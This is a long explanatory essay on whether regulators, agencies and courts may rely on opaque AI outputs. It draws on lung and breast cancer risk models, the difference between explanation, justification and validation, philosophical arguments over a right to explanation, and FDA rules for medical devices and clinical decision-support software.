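# When institutions may rely on AI outputs that nobody can explain

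## What does it mean that nobody can explain an AI output?

An AI output is unexplained when nobody can give a true account of how the system reached it. The output may be a prediction, score, classification or recommendation, such as an estimate of a patient's risk of cancer from a scan or of an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Many AI systems now produce unexplained outputs with high measured accuracy. Their developers may be able to show that a system performs well without being able to say how it arrived at any particular answer. This is a practical problem for public institutions, which often have to give grounds for what they do, as when a regulator lets a product onto the market, a government agency refuses a claim, or a court decides what happened.

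Researchers at MIT, the Mass General Cancer Center in Boston and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan built Sybil, a model that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose chest CT scan. According to *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer risk* (MIT News, 2023), Sybil achieved AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for cancers within one year when tested on scans from three sources. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some of the scans showed no cancer that a person could find. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the developers, recalled that the team "couldn't quite see where the cancer was", although the model still had some power to predict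 which lung would develop it. Lecia Sequist, an oncologist on the team, told Mass General Brigham, the cancer center's parent organization, that Sybil detects "patterns humans can't appreciate". *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* (2025), a paper on a different model, states that it remained unclear which image features Sybil captures.

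### How a model comes to hold a rule that nobody wrote

A programmer writes the rules in an ordinary computer program. To flag dangerous lung nodules (small dense spots, most of them harmless), a programmer might write a rule that any nodule with a jagged edge and above a certain width is high risk. Anyone who reads the program can find that rule and dispute it.

Sybil contains no such line. Its developers started with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They trained it on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study whose records show which participants later developed cancer. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of scans at more than 28,000. For each scan, the network calculated a risk figure from the pixel values. A training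 procedure then compared that figure with what had happened to the patient and adjusted each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After very many rounds, the developers fixed the parameters, which now serve as Sybil's rule for calculating risk.

Radiologists marked the tumors on hundreds of scans, and training pushed the network to give weight to the marked regions. But nobody wrote down what in those regions should raise or lower the score.

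Anyone with access to an AI model can inspect every parameter, and every step is arithmetic that a person with enough time could do by hand. But no single parameter stands for anything a radiologist would recognize, and the result depends on all of them together. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls a model a "black box" when people cannot understand, at an ordinary human level, the function that links its inputs to its outputs. Developers accept this because, as *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) points out, a more complicated function can always fit the training data more closely.

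A pattern may make no sense to people even when they can read it. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, imagines an algorithm that predicts which shoes a person will like from the fruit the person buys for breakfast. Even if the correlation were real and everyone knew about it, no one would have a reason for the prediction. Bell treats this as a threat to administrative law separate from opacity.

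### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

An official who hears that "nobody can explain" a score needs to find out why. *How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. For example, a lender may use a simple table of points but refuse to show it to anyone. The second is lack of skill, as when a judge receives the source code but cannot read it. The third is complexity, when even an expert with full access to the model cannot understand how it works.

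Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity call for different remedies. A court order, an inspection power or a term in a purchasing contract can end secrecy. An expert witness or a trained official can make up for a judge's lack of skill. None of these remedies helps with complexity, as the example of Sybil shows. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) notes that Sybil's model and code are free to download. Anyone with the training can run it and print out every parameter, but still won't know what produced a given patient's score. Sybil is therefore an opaque model, meaning one whose workings people cannot follow even with full access to its code and parameters.

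Sybil is not unusual. *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* (2023) describes a model that uses ordinary chest X-rays to predict deaths from lung disease, and acknowledges that it "remains unknown" which findings in the image matter for the prediction. The paper calls this a common drawback of deep learning, the family of methods that uses large neural networks. Researchers are working on the problem, although *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted its main effort from fully understanding such networks toward nearer-term safety uses.

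One product can combine all of these obstacles. If a company sells an opaque model and keeps it secret, forcing the company to disclose the model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. If the secret model turns out to be a short scoring table, the company could have explained it all along but chose not to.

### Explanation, justification and validation

Much of the disagreement about opaque models comes from confusing explanation with justification and validation. An explanation is a true account of what made the system produce a particular output. A justification is a set of facts and rules that support a decision, whether or not they produced it. Validation is testing a system's outputs against known correct answers to measure how often it errs, and for whom.

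An institution can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a benefits agency refuses a disability claim after a model scores the claimant as fit for work.

- The agency's engineers might trace the low score to a smudged form that the software misread. That is an explanation. It gives no ground for refusing the claim, and if nobody has ever tested the model, the agency has no validation either.
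- The file might contain a medical report showing that the claimant can do her old job, along with a regulation that denies benefits to people who can. The agency then has a justification, even if nobody knows what moved the score and nobody has checked the model's error rate.
- The agency might have run the model on thousands of old claims with known correct outcomes and found few mistakes. That is validation. It says nothing about what drove this score, and the file may hold no facts that support this refusal.

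Legal writers often use "explanation" more broadly. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) adopts a definition under which an explanation is any answer to a question that helps its audience understand, and notes that legal explanations may go beyond describing causes. Under this definition, a good justification can count as an explanation. The narrower sense is more useful for opaque models because it distinguishes between what an agency can assemble from the file and what only the model's workings could supply.

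Several groups have validated Sybil on patients in different countries. Sobieski and colleagues write that this confirms that the model works, but "not why or when it might fail". They used a second AI model, which generates realistic lung tissue, to replace the nodules in real scans with healthy tissue, then ran the altered scans through Sybil and recorded how much the score changed. Two radiologists who examined 40 small blocks of tissue, half of them synthetic, could not reliably tell which were real. The score often responded to the nodules that would worry a radiologist. In one patient without cancer, however, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. Another patient had cancer and correctly received a high score, but the malignant nodules made no net contribution to it, and nearly all of it came from the rest of the scan.

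The electrode finding at least partly explains that score, and it removes any justification for acting on the score, because electrodes are not evidence of cancer. Counting right answers would never have exposed the problem in the other patient's case, because that case would be counted as a success.

The audit by Sobieski and colleagues has limits. It relies on partly synthetic scans, and a few striking cases do not establish how often such errors occur in a screening program. It also identifies which parts of a scan changed the score, but not which features of those parts mattered. The researchers studied the nodules' contribution more closely than the score that remains when the nodules are removed. In some patients they traced influence to particular objects, such as the electrodes, and they found a preliminary link between the remaining score and the patient's age, which the network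 may pick up from signs such as bone density. In one of their two datasets, nodules contributed almost nothing to the scores of a sizeable group of patients with confirmed cancer, so those scores are still largely unexplained.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An institution that wants explanations can try to avoid opaque models by using interpretable ones, such as points tables, short decision trees or weighted sums of a few factors. These models are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so the calculation itself is the explanation.

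A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards, by a second method or by the model itself. Babic and colleagues describe one version, in which developers fit a simple second model to the opaque model's predictions, rather than to the original data, and offer the simple model's logic as the explanation. The opaque model still makes the predictions, and the simple model cannot match it perfectly, because then the two would not differ. The reasons the simple model supplies are therefore, in their words, "not necessarily the actual reasons" for the prediction. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it identifies what actually drove the output. Sovrano and colleagues observe that if a model discriminates, a faithful explanation shows this, so a faithful explanation is not always reassuring.

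Mirai is an opaque model that predicts breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from mammograms. Its performance held up on data from seven hospitals on three continents, yet "no one knew how it made its decisions", said Jon Donnelly of Duke University in *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) fed Mirai mirrored images, so that the left and right breasts matched exactly. Its risk scores came out low even for patients with lesions that needed attention, so the scores evidently relied heavily on differences between the two breasts.

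They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that clue. It keeps Mirai's first stage, a neural network that converts each image into a grid of numerical features, and replaces the rest with a calculation that people can follow. The calculation measures the difference between the left and right breasts at each location, finds the area where the difference is greatest, and averages the results from the two camera angles. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 against Mirai's 0.84 for cancer within one year, and 0.66 against 0.71 for cancer within five years. But a radiologist can see which area produced AsymMirai's score and may notice that an implant or a badly positioned breast has distorted it.

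AsymMirai is interpretable only in its last steps, though, because nobody can interpret the features its first stage produces. It also does not explain Mirai. The two models' scores correlate at about 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. For one woman with implants who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai gave a moderate risk and Mirai a low one. Anyone who used AsymMirai to explain Mirai's score for her would have described a calculation that Mirai did not make.

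### Explaining a system and explaining an output

Someone may also ask for an explanation of the system as a whole. Sybil's developers can explain what the model is for, which scans they trained it on, how they designed the network and how it performed in tests. They can also say that the training data came only from smokers, because the trial enrolled nobody else. But none of this explains why a particular patient's risk came out high.

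The two kinds of explanation usually go to different people. In Strandburg's simplest picture, decision-makers explain individual outcomes to the people affected, and explain their design choices to the public and to oversight bodies. Explaining the design choices can expose serious faults even if the model stays opaque. For example, a judge considering pretrial release may want to know how likely the defendant is to commit a serious crime, but the available data record arrests for any crime. Anyone who knows what the developers trained the model to predict can spot that mismatch. However, Strandburg warns that scrutinizing the data, input features and test results is not equivalent to scrutinizing the rule's logic, which is how rulemakers normally catch problems before a rule does harm.

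European law imposes duties concerning both AI systems and individual decisions. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation and instructions for use. For many of these systems, anyone who uses one to help make a decision must also give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of that decision.

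No amount of information about a system as a whole can explain its output in a single case. Bell argues that, in government decisions, experts can report an algorithm's conclusion that people with certain attributes generally warrant certain treatment, but they cannot claim the algorithm has established that a particular person deserves it.

### Regulators, agencies and courts

How much that matters depends on what the institution is doing. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, approves a product for general use rather than for a particular patient, so the system's overall record is directly relevant to its decision. According to Babic and colleagues, a substantial share of the AI-based devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2021 used opaque models.

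Agencies decide whether a person receives disability benefits, keeps an immigration status or obtains a license. Some of these decisions are partly predictions, since a licensing body has to judge whether an applicant will meet professional standards. Agencies can also rely on a model to different degrees. The US Social Security Administration has used one to estimate which disability claims will probably succeed and to move those up the queue, while a human judge still decides each claim. An agency that let the model's score decide the claim would be relying on it far more.

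A court finds facts, usually about the past. In Bell's example, a plaintiff blames a chemical for a disease. Population studies may prove that the chemical can cause the disease and estimate the risk accurately, but the court has to determine whether it caused this plaintiff's disease.

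## Why do institutions owe explanations at all?

People often demand explanations from institutions that make decisions about them, even when nobody has shown that a decision was wrong. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* recounts how Sarah Bax, a math teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Whether proof of the measure's accuracy would have answered her depends on what an explanation is for.

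### What explanations are for

The most obvious purpose of explanations is to catch errors. Strandburg describes a "show your work" effect, in which people who have to write out their reasoning tend to notice the gaps in it, and take more care if they expect critics to read it. Validation can serve much of the same purpose, and it also detects errors that nobody noticed while reasoning. But it measures only the overall error rate. If a model that screens benefit claims is right 95 times in 100, the agency can expect about five of the next hundred outputs to be wrong, but it won't know which five.

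An explanation can also show that a decision did not rest on a factor the law forbids. A good record of accuracy may even mislead here, because using a forbidden factor can improve it. Suppose the law bars a licensing body from holding past illness against an applicant. A model might infer illness from gaps in her work history and so predict more accurately who will leave the profession. Comparing error rates between groups can expose some of these problems, as can changing one input and running the model again, but both tests require more than counting right answers.

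Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what to dispute. A claimant whose low score was caused by a smudged form could send a clean copy, but only if she knew the form was the problem. The model's 95% success rate does not help her find the mistake, and the agency can cite it against her. The agency could still correct the mistake without an explanation by having an official decide the claim again, but she would have to ask for this without knowing whether she had grounds or what evidence to send.

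People also want to know what to do differently next time. A model's accuracy doesn't help them with this, but even a very incomplete explanation may. A lender can rerun its model with one input changed and tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had owed $2,000 less. She then knows how to get a better score from the same model, but not whether paying down the debt would make her a safer borrower, since the model may have learned only a correlation.

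Institutions also need explanations themselves, to learn from failures and repair them. An agency can tell from a falling success rate that something is wrong, and retraining the model on newer data may fix it, but the agency cannot locate the fault from the rate alone. Strandburg adds that the people who apply a rule need to understand it well enough to combine it with everything else they know. A judge can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing how legislators chose it, but needs to know the basis for a recommended sentence to depart from it sensibly. Similarly, an official with a model's unexplained score and a doctor's letter cannot tell whether the score already reflects the illness the letter describes.

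Finally, giving people reasons may be a way of respecting their ability to weigh those reasons for themselves. If so, an institution may owe someone an explanation even when its decision is correct and the explanation would change nothing, and a record of accuracy could not replace that explanation.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for relying on validation in 2019, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* to answer it. London points out that doctors often lack the nearly complete understanding of causes that lets structural engineers explain why an arch bears a load. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century while its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence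 that such treatments help, above all from clinical trials, justifies using them.

Plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early when people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not.

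London concludes that careful testing deserves more weight than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy. If an opaque model detects more disease than an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

London applies the same reasoning to a case that critics of opaque models often cite. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but treating a low score as a sign that a patient needed little care would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network may have been accurate about the risk of death under standard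 care, which is a different question from who needs care. He would confine each system to the specific decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate. That rule is sound, but someone must first notice that the two questions differ, and reading the model can help them do so.

Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy does not guarantee better health. A drug trial can measure what happens to patients, whereas a test of a diagnostic model may measure only whether its answers are right. A right answer helps only if a clinician acts on it appropriately. Experts sometimes reject an algorithm's good advice even after watching it perform well, and they do so more often when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore help patients more. This objection is serious for anyone who cites accuracy figures alone, but less so for London, who also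 asks for trials that compare a system with standard care and measure clinically important outcomes. Such trials would capture the effects of clinicians' reactions.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. If she is right, London's dilemma may arise less often than he supposes. AsymMirai, however, was less accurate than Mirai.

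The drug analogy suits device regulators, who also judge products by their general effects, but it fits other institutions less well. Doctor and patient usually want the same result, and they can often find out later whether they got it. A claimant and a benefits agency may want opposite results, and if the agency refuses her claim, its decision must be both correct and lawful. The public also seems to treat medicine as a special case. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues mention, citizens' juries were less inclined to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

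### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states the two positions as claims about when a clinician may use an opaque model's output:

- **Validation View:** If a device has been through validation to the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices, a clinician is justified in using its output.
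- **Explanation View:** A clinician is justified in using the output only if she is offered a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the model produced it.

According to the Validation View, validation is sufficient for relying on a device, while the Explanation View holds that an explanation is necessary. The two views conflict when a validated device comes without explanations. Both could also be false, because validation might be insufficient in some cases where adding something other than an explanation, such as further evidence about the patient, would be enough.

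Holm himself thinks that validation may sometimes be enough, but not where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he borrows from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very reliable, but not why this operation is predicted to turn out better than the alternatives. Holm thinks this leaves them without a central piece of information they need to deliberate. He adds that a prediction alone cannot settle the choice, which also depends on what the patient values. She may reject the treatment with the best odds if it would end an activity that matters greatly to her.

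The example shows that the patient needs more than a success rate, but it is less clear that she needs an explanation of the model. Trial results comparing the operation with other treatments in similar women would give her a justification to weigh, whether or not they influenced the ranking. Holm's requirement matters most when no such evidence exists and the recommendation rests on a pattern that only the model has found. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and also stops short of a general rule, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

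### Respect and self-advocacy

An agency that refuses a benefit exercises power over someone who usually cannot take her claim elsewhere. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving her reasons is part of treating her as a rational agent. They imagine an official who turns down a request for benefits and, when asked why, answers only by explaining who appointed her, when, and under which laws, and by showing that she takes care to avoid bias. Her answer may be true and may be good evidence that she is fit for her job, but the applicant still does not know why the official refused the request. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an agency does much the same when it answers a question about one decision by describing a model's design and training data.

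The agency might reply that a good track record is itself a reason to follow the model. Administrative law sometimes accepts such indirect reasons, for example when an agency must choose under real uncertainty and the facts do not favor any option. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that in such a case no more direct reason exists for the agency to give. With an opaque model, something in the data supposedly makes one outcome more likely, and the agency acts on it without being able to tell the person what it is. They call this loss a "normative cost", meaning that something of moral value is missing even if the decision was worth making. They accept that greater speed and accuracy will often justify the loss. They worry more that if enough public decisions depend on opaque models, people may come to experience government as something nobody can understand.

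Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on more practical grounds. She argues that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting their conduct to them, and contesting mistakes. This interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Her example of someone denied self-advocacy is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The authorities execute him without ever telling him the charge, so he could neither have obeyed the rule he supposedly broke nor appealed against the verdict. The complaint applies equally to opaque bureaucracies that use no computers. The right she proposes covers explanations based on an institution's rules, but not a full account of every output. It also covers causal explanations at the level of a whole population, which experts would provide free of charge.

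These arguments differ on decisions that are correct but unexplained. Suppose a disability claimant can do her old job. A well-validated opaque model scores her as fit for work, and the agency refuses her claim, giving her only the score and the model's success rate. The refusal is correct, but by Vredenburgh's standard the agency has still let her down, because she cannot tell that it is correct and may spend months on a hopeless appeal. The agency could remedy most of this by showing her the rule and a medical report that meets it, even if the model stays opaque.

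Sarid and Ben-Zvi also think it matters whether the official refused the claim because of the report. If she did, she can give the claimant her actual reasons. If she followed the score and then searched the file for support, the report is a pretext, even if it would justify the refusal. If the agency has only the score, the claimant still loses something. That loss alone does not make the refusal wrong, since claimants as a group may gain more from a lower error rate than they lose by not getting reasons.

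Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a general right to one. They argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get, or worse than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They concede that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to establish that these cases are rare, because no other check would reveal them. The argument is most persuasive when explanations are a means to something else, such as correcting mistakes. It is weaker against Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that giving reasons is part of respect itself, and who in any case claim only that something is lost when reasons are withheld.

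### Are human deciders any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through her brain. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent respectable ones afterwards. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Stated reasons may not even need to be good. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone cut into the line for a photocopier if the person added the empty reason that they had to make copies.

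Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to demands for access to a model's inner workings, since nobody asks officials to describe their brain activity. Officials explain themselves by saying what they believed, what they were trying to achieve and how much weight they gave to each factor. They argue that a comparable summary from a machine should be enough, and that standards should be stricter where more is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

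The public is more suspicious of machines than of human decision-makers, but this is weak evidence against machines. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the objection after splitting it into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Strandburg's response to the "black box" comparison casts doubt on the second premise. She argues that institutions require people to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. A written reason commits an official to grounds that others can check against the file and the rules, even if it doesn't reveal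 what went on in her head. On this view, human opacity is a reason to put safeguards around machines as well.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi dispute the first premise. Facts about an official's neurons might explain her decision causally, but they could not support it. The law requires the considerations that she took to favor the decision and acted on. Anyone reviewing the decision can ask her for these, confront her with contrary evidence and look for signs of bad faith. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the US census, the Supreme Court looked beyond the official record to examine the government's actual reasoning. The evidence that people misreport their motives weakens this reply, because questioning will not always produce a true explanation, but it does at least produce a claim that someone can test. Some AI systems can also answer questions about their outputs, but their answers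 help explain an output only if they are faithful.

People also share a sense of what is relevant with those they judge. Sarid and Ben-Zvi observe that lawyers can criticize officials' reasons effectively because officials think, in principle, the way lawyers do. A radiologist would not treat ECG electrodes as a sign of cancer, but they raised Sybil's score. Human decision-makers do get distracted by irrelevant things, such as whether a loan applicant is well dressed. Institutions know to look out for these familiar failings, but a factor that nobody would have thought of is much harder to guard against.

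Human errors are also less uniform than a model's. Suppose each official wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If a second official reconsiders every refusal, only one valid claim in a hundred will be refused twice. If a model with the same error rate makes both decisions from the same file, the second repeats the first, and one valid claim in ten still fails. Real officials share training and prejudices, so a second human opinion helps less than this calculation suggests. Uniform errors are also easier to detect by testing, and developers can correct them everywhere at once.

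Zerilli and colleagues consider a related worry, that one algorithm can be used to make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's decisions also bind everyone in the country. But a supreme court normally publishes its reasoning, so lawyers who think it has made a mistake know what to argue against in the next case.

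## May a regulator approve a medical device that nobody can explain?

American and European law both allow a medical device onto the market even if nobody can explain its outputs. Manufacturers must supply evidence that the device works, along with extensive information about how they built and tested it. Under one American rule, however, software that lets doctors check the basis of its advice can be exempt from device regulation.

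### What a manufacturer has to prove

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population. The FDA must reach both conclusions from "valid scientific evidence". This evidence can come from well-controlled trials, weaker studies, well-documented case histories or substantial experience with a device already on sale, but not from isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

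These definitions do not cover how a device produces its results. Suppose a trial showed that patients lived longer when an opaque model had checked their scans for cancer. The manufacturer could rely on that trial without knowing what the model responded to.

The FDA treats drugs in much the same way. If nobody knows how a prescription drug works, FDA rules require the manufacturer to state this in the label's section on mechanism of action. The label of levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, includes such a statement. London's comparison between opaque models and drugs such as lithium therefore fits the agency's existing practice. The comparison works less well for diagnostic software that manufacturers have tested only against a reference standard (an accepted correct answer, such as a biopsy result) and not for its effect on patients.

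### Three routes to the American market

The evidence a manufacturer must submit depends on the device's risk class and on whether something similar is already on sale. Class I covers simple products such as bandages. Class II devices may have to meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one category of device. Class III covers the devices with the highest risks.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The application must also include a full statement of the device's "principle or principles of operation", which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an explanation. But a manufacturer can presumably meet this requirement for a neural network by describing its inputs, design and training, which explains the system as a whole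 but not its individual outputs.

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Act, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to one that uses no AI. A manufacturer can therefore claim equivalence for a device that replaces a programmer's rules with ones nobody can read.

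The De Novo route is for devices that have no predicate but pose only low or moderate risk. If the FDA finds that general and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, it creates a new category, and later products can use the first device as their predicate.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counted 1,247 authorized AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) came through 510(k) and only 16 were in Class III. The total has since reached 1,357, a figure that IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, attributes to a Reuters report of February 2026. The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024. These counts do not separate opaque models from ones simple enough to follow.

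### What the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. One is that users should get clear information about a product's intended use, its training and test data, its performance in relevant subgroups and its known limitations. In 2024 the same regulators added principles on transparency, in which they asked manufacturers to share a device's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, but only "when available". They thus accepted that this information would be unavailable for some devices.

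In its much more detailed 2025 draft, the FDA acknowledges that AI devices can be hard to understand because of "the opacity of many models" and because models may rely on correlations with no obvious biological basis. It does not tell manufacturers to avoid such models, but asks for a technical description of each one, covering its inputs, architecture, parameters and training, in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". An expert could use that description to build a second model and still not know why either model gave a particular patient a high score.

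The FDA's labeling recommendations are meant to help doctors judge how far to trust a device. The agency recommends that the label state that the device uses AI, what its output means, where the data came from and how well the device performs for different groups of patients. Doctors can use this information without knowing what drove a particular output. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that diagnosis.

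The FDA accepts that explainability tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in it. A common example is a heatmap, which colors the areas of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. But the agency warns that poorly designed tools "could also significantly mislead users". It asks manufacturers to validate any tools they include, though it does not ask every manufacturer to include one.

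This document is a non-binding draft, and even final FDA guidance consists of recommendations unless it cites a legal requirement. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its device guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents, and Kim was still citing the draft in 2026. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers only planned updates to AI devices.

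### Do FDA reviewers now demand explanations?

Some people in the industry believe that the FDA has become stricter than these documents suggest. In the trade-press article *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*, Ramnath and Narayanan declare that strong metrics are no longer enough for a black box and that approval requires algorithmic transparency. They describe a diagnostic tool that detects 99 of every 100 patients who have the disease (99% sensitivity). The FDA sends its manufacturer a deficiency letter, a formal request for more information, because reviewers cannot determine what the tool is doing or why.

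The case is hypothetical, although Ramnath and Narayanan say that manufacturers increasingly report this pattern. They concede that the FDA has no guidance on explainability and infer a standard from three other documents. The first is the 2021 set of machine learning principles, whose transparency requirement Ramnath and Narayanan call "not discretionary", although regulators issued it as guiding principles. The second, the guidance on planned updates, applies only to manufacturers who want advance permission to change a model.

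Their third source is an international document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. They say it requires developers to show a clinical connection between the software's output and the patient's condition, and they conclude that developers must be able to explain their models. That doesn't follow, because a study can show that patients with high scores are more likely to develop cancer later, even if nobody can explain the model. The FDA also withdrew its own guidance on the subject on January 7, 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. That guidance appears to be the FDA's version of the same document.

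Much of the article's practical advice is sounder than its headline claim. Ramnath and Narayanan tell manufacturers to document their data, report results by subgroup and explain how clinicians should use the output, all of which the FDA's draft also recommends. They also say that making a device comprehensible does not mean exposing its internal workings. But in their closing checklist they ask whether a manufacturer can show "exactly which inputs drove each output", and the draft does not require this. Individual reviewers may still ask for it, since the FDA can request more information about any application. Deficiency letters usually stay private, and the article is weak evidence of how often reviewers make this request.

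### What cleared imaging products show doctors

The products the FDA has cleared are better evidence of what it accepts. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the FDA's public summaries of AI products that help doctors interpret medical images. They found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products, and recorded what each product showed the doctor besides its prediction.

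The products most often offered no explanation. Those that did usually marked a location, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five described a finding in words, such as calling a lesion "round", five gave measurements, and one displayed similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual, which here means a minimally altered image that would have reversed the prediction.

These figures are based on a broad definition of explanation. McNamara and colleagues counted anything that might help a clinician understand or trust the prediction, even a box around a lump. They worked from documents, so they could not test whether the explanations were faithful.

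The main reason so many products explain nothing is that 59% of them are for triage. Triage software flags suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, but it does not mark where the problem is. All 14 products for detecting bleeding in the brain were triage software. The core study that the FDA requires for triage products tests how well the software performs on its own. A doctor still interprets the scan, so an unexplained flag should affect only how soon that happens. But doctors may infer more from it, and the FDA has had to remind them that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

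### How giving reasons can take software out of regulation

Congress created the exemption for decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the device statute. The section removes software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
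2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

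The first condition excludes models like Sybil and Mirai because they analyze images, so they would remain regulated even if every score were completely explained. The third excludes software that advises patients directly. An explanation can therefore change the legal category only of software that advises professionals using records, reported results and medical literature.

For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers identify its purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts for each patient and point out anything missing. The FDA expects the background information however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. It does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a doctor would have no time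 to review anything and would be more likely to accept the software's recommendation.

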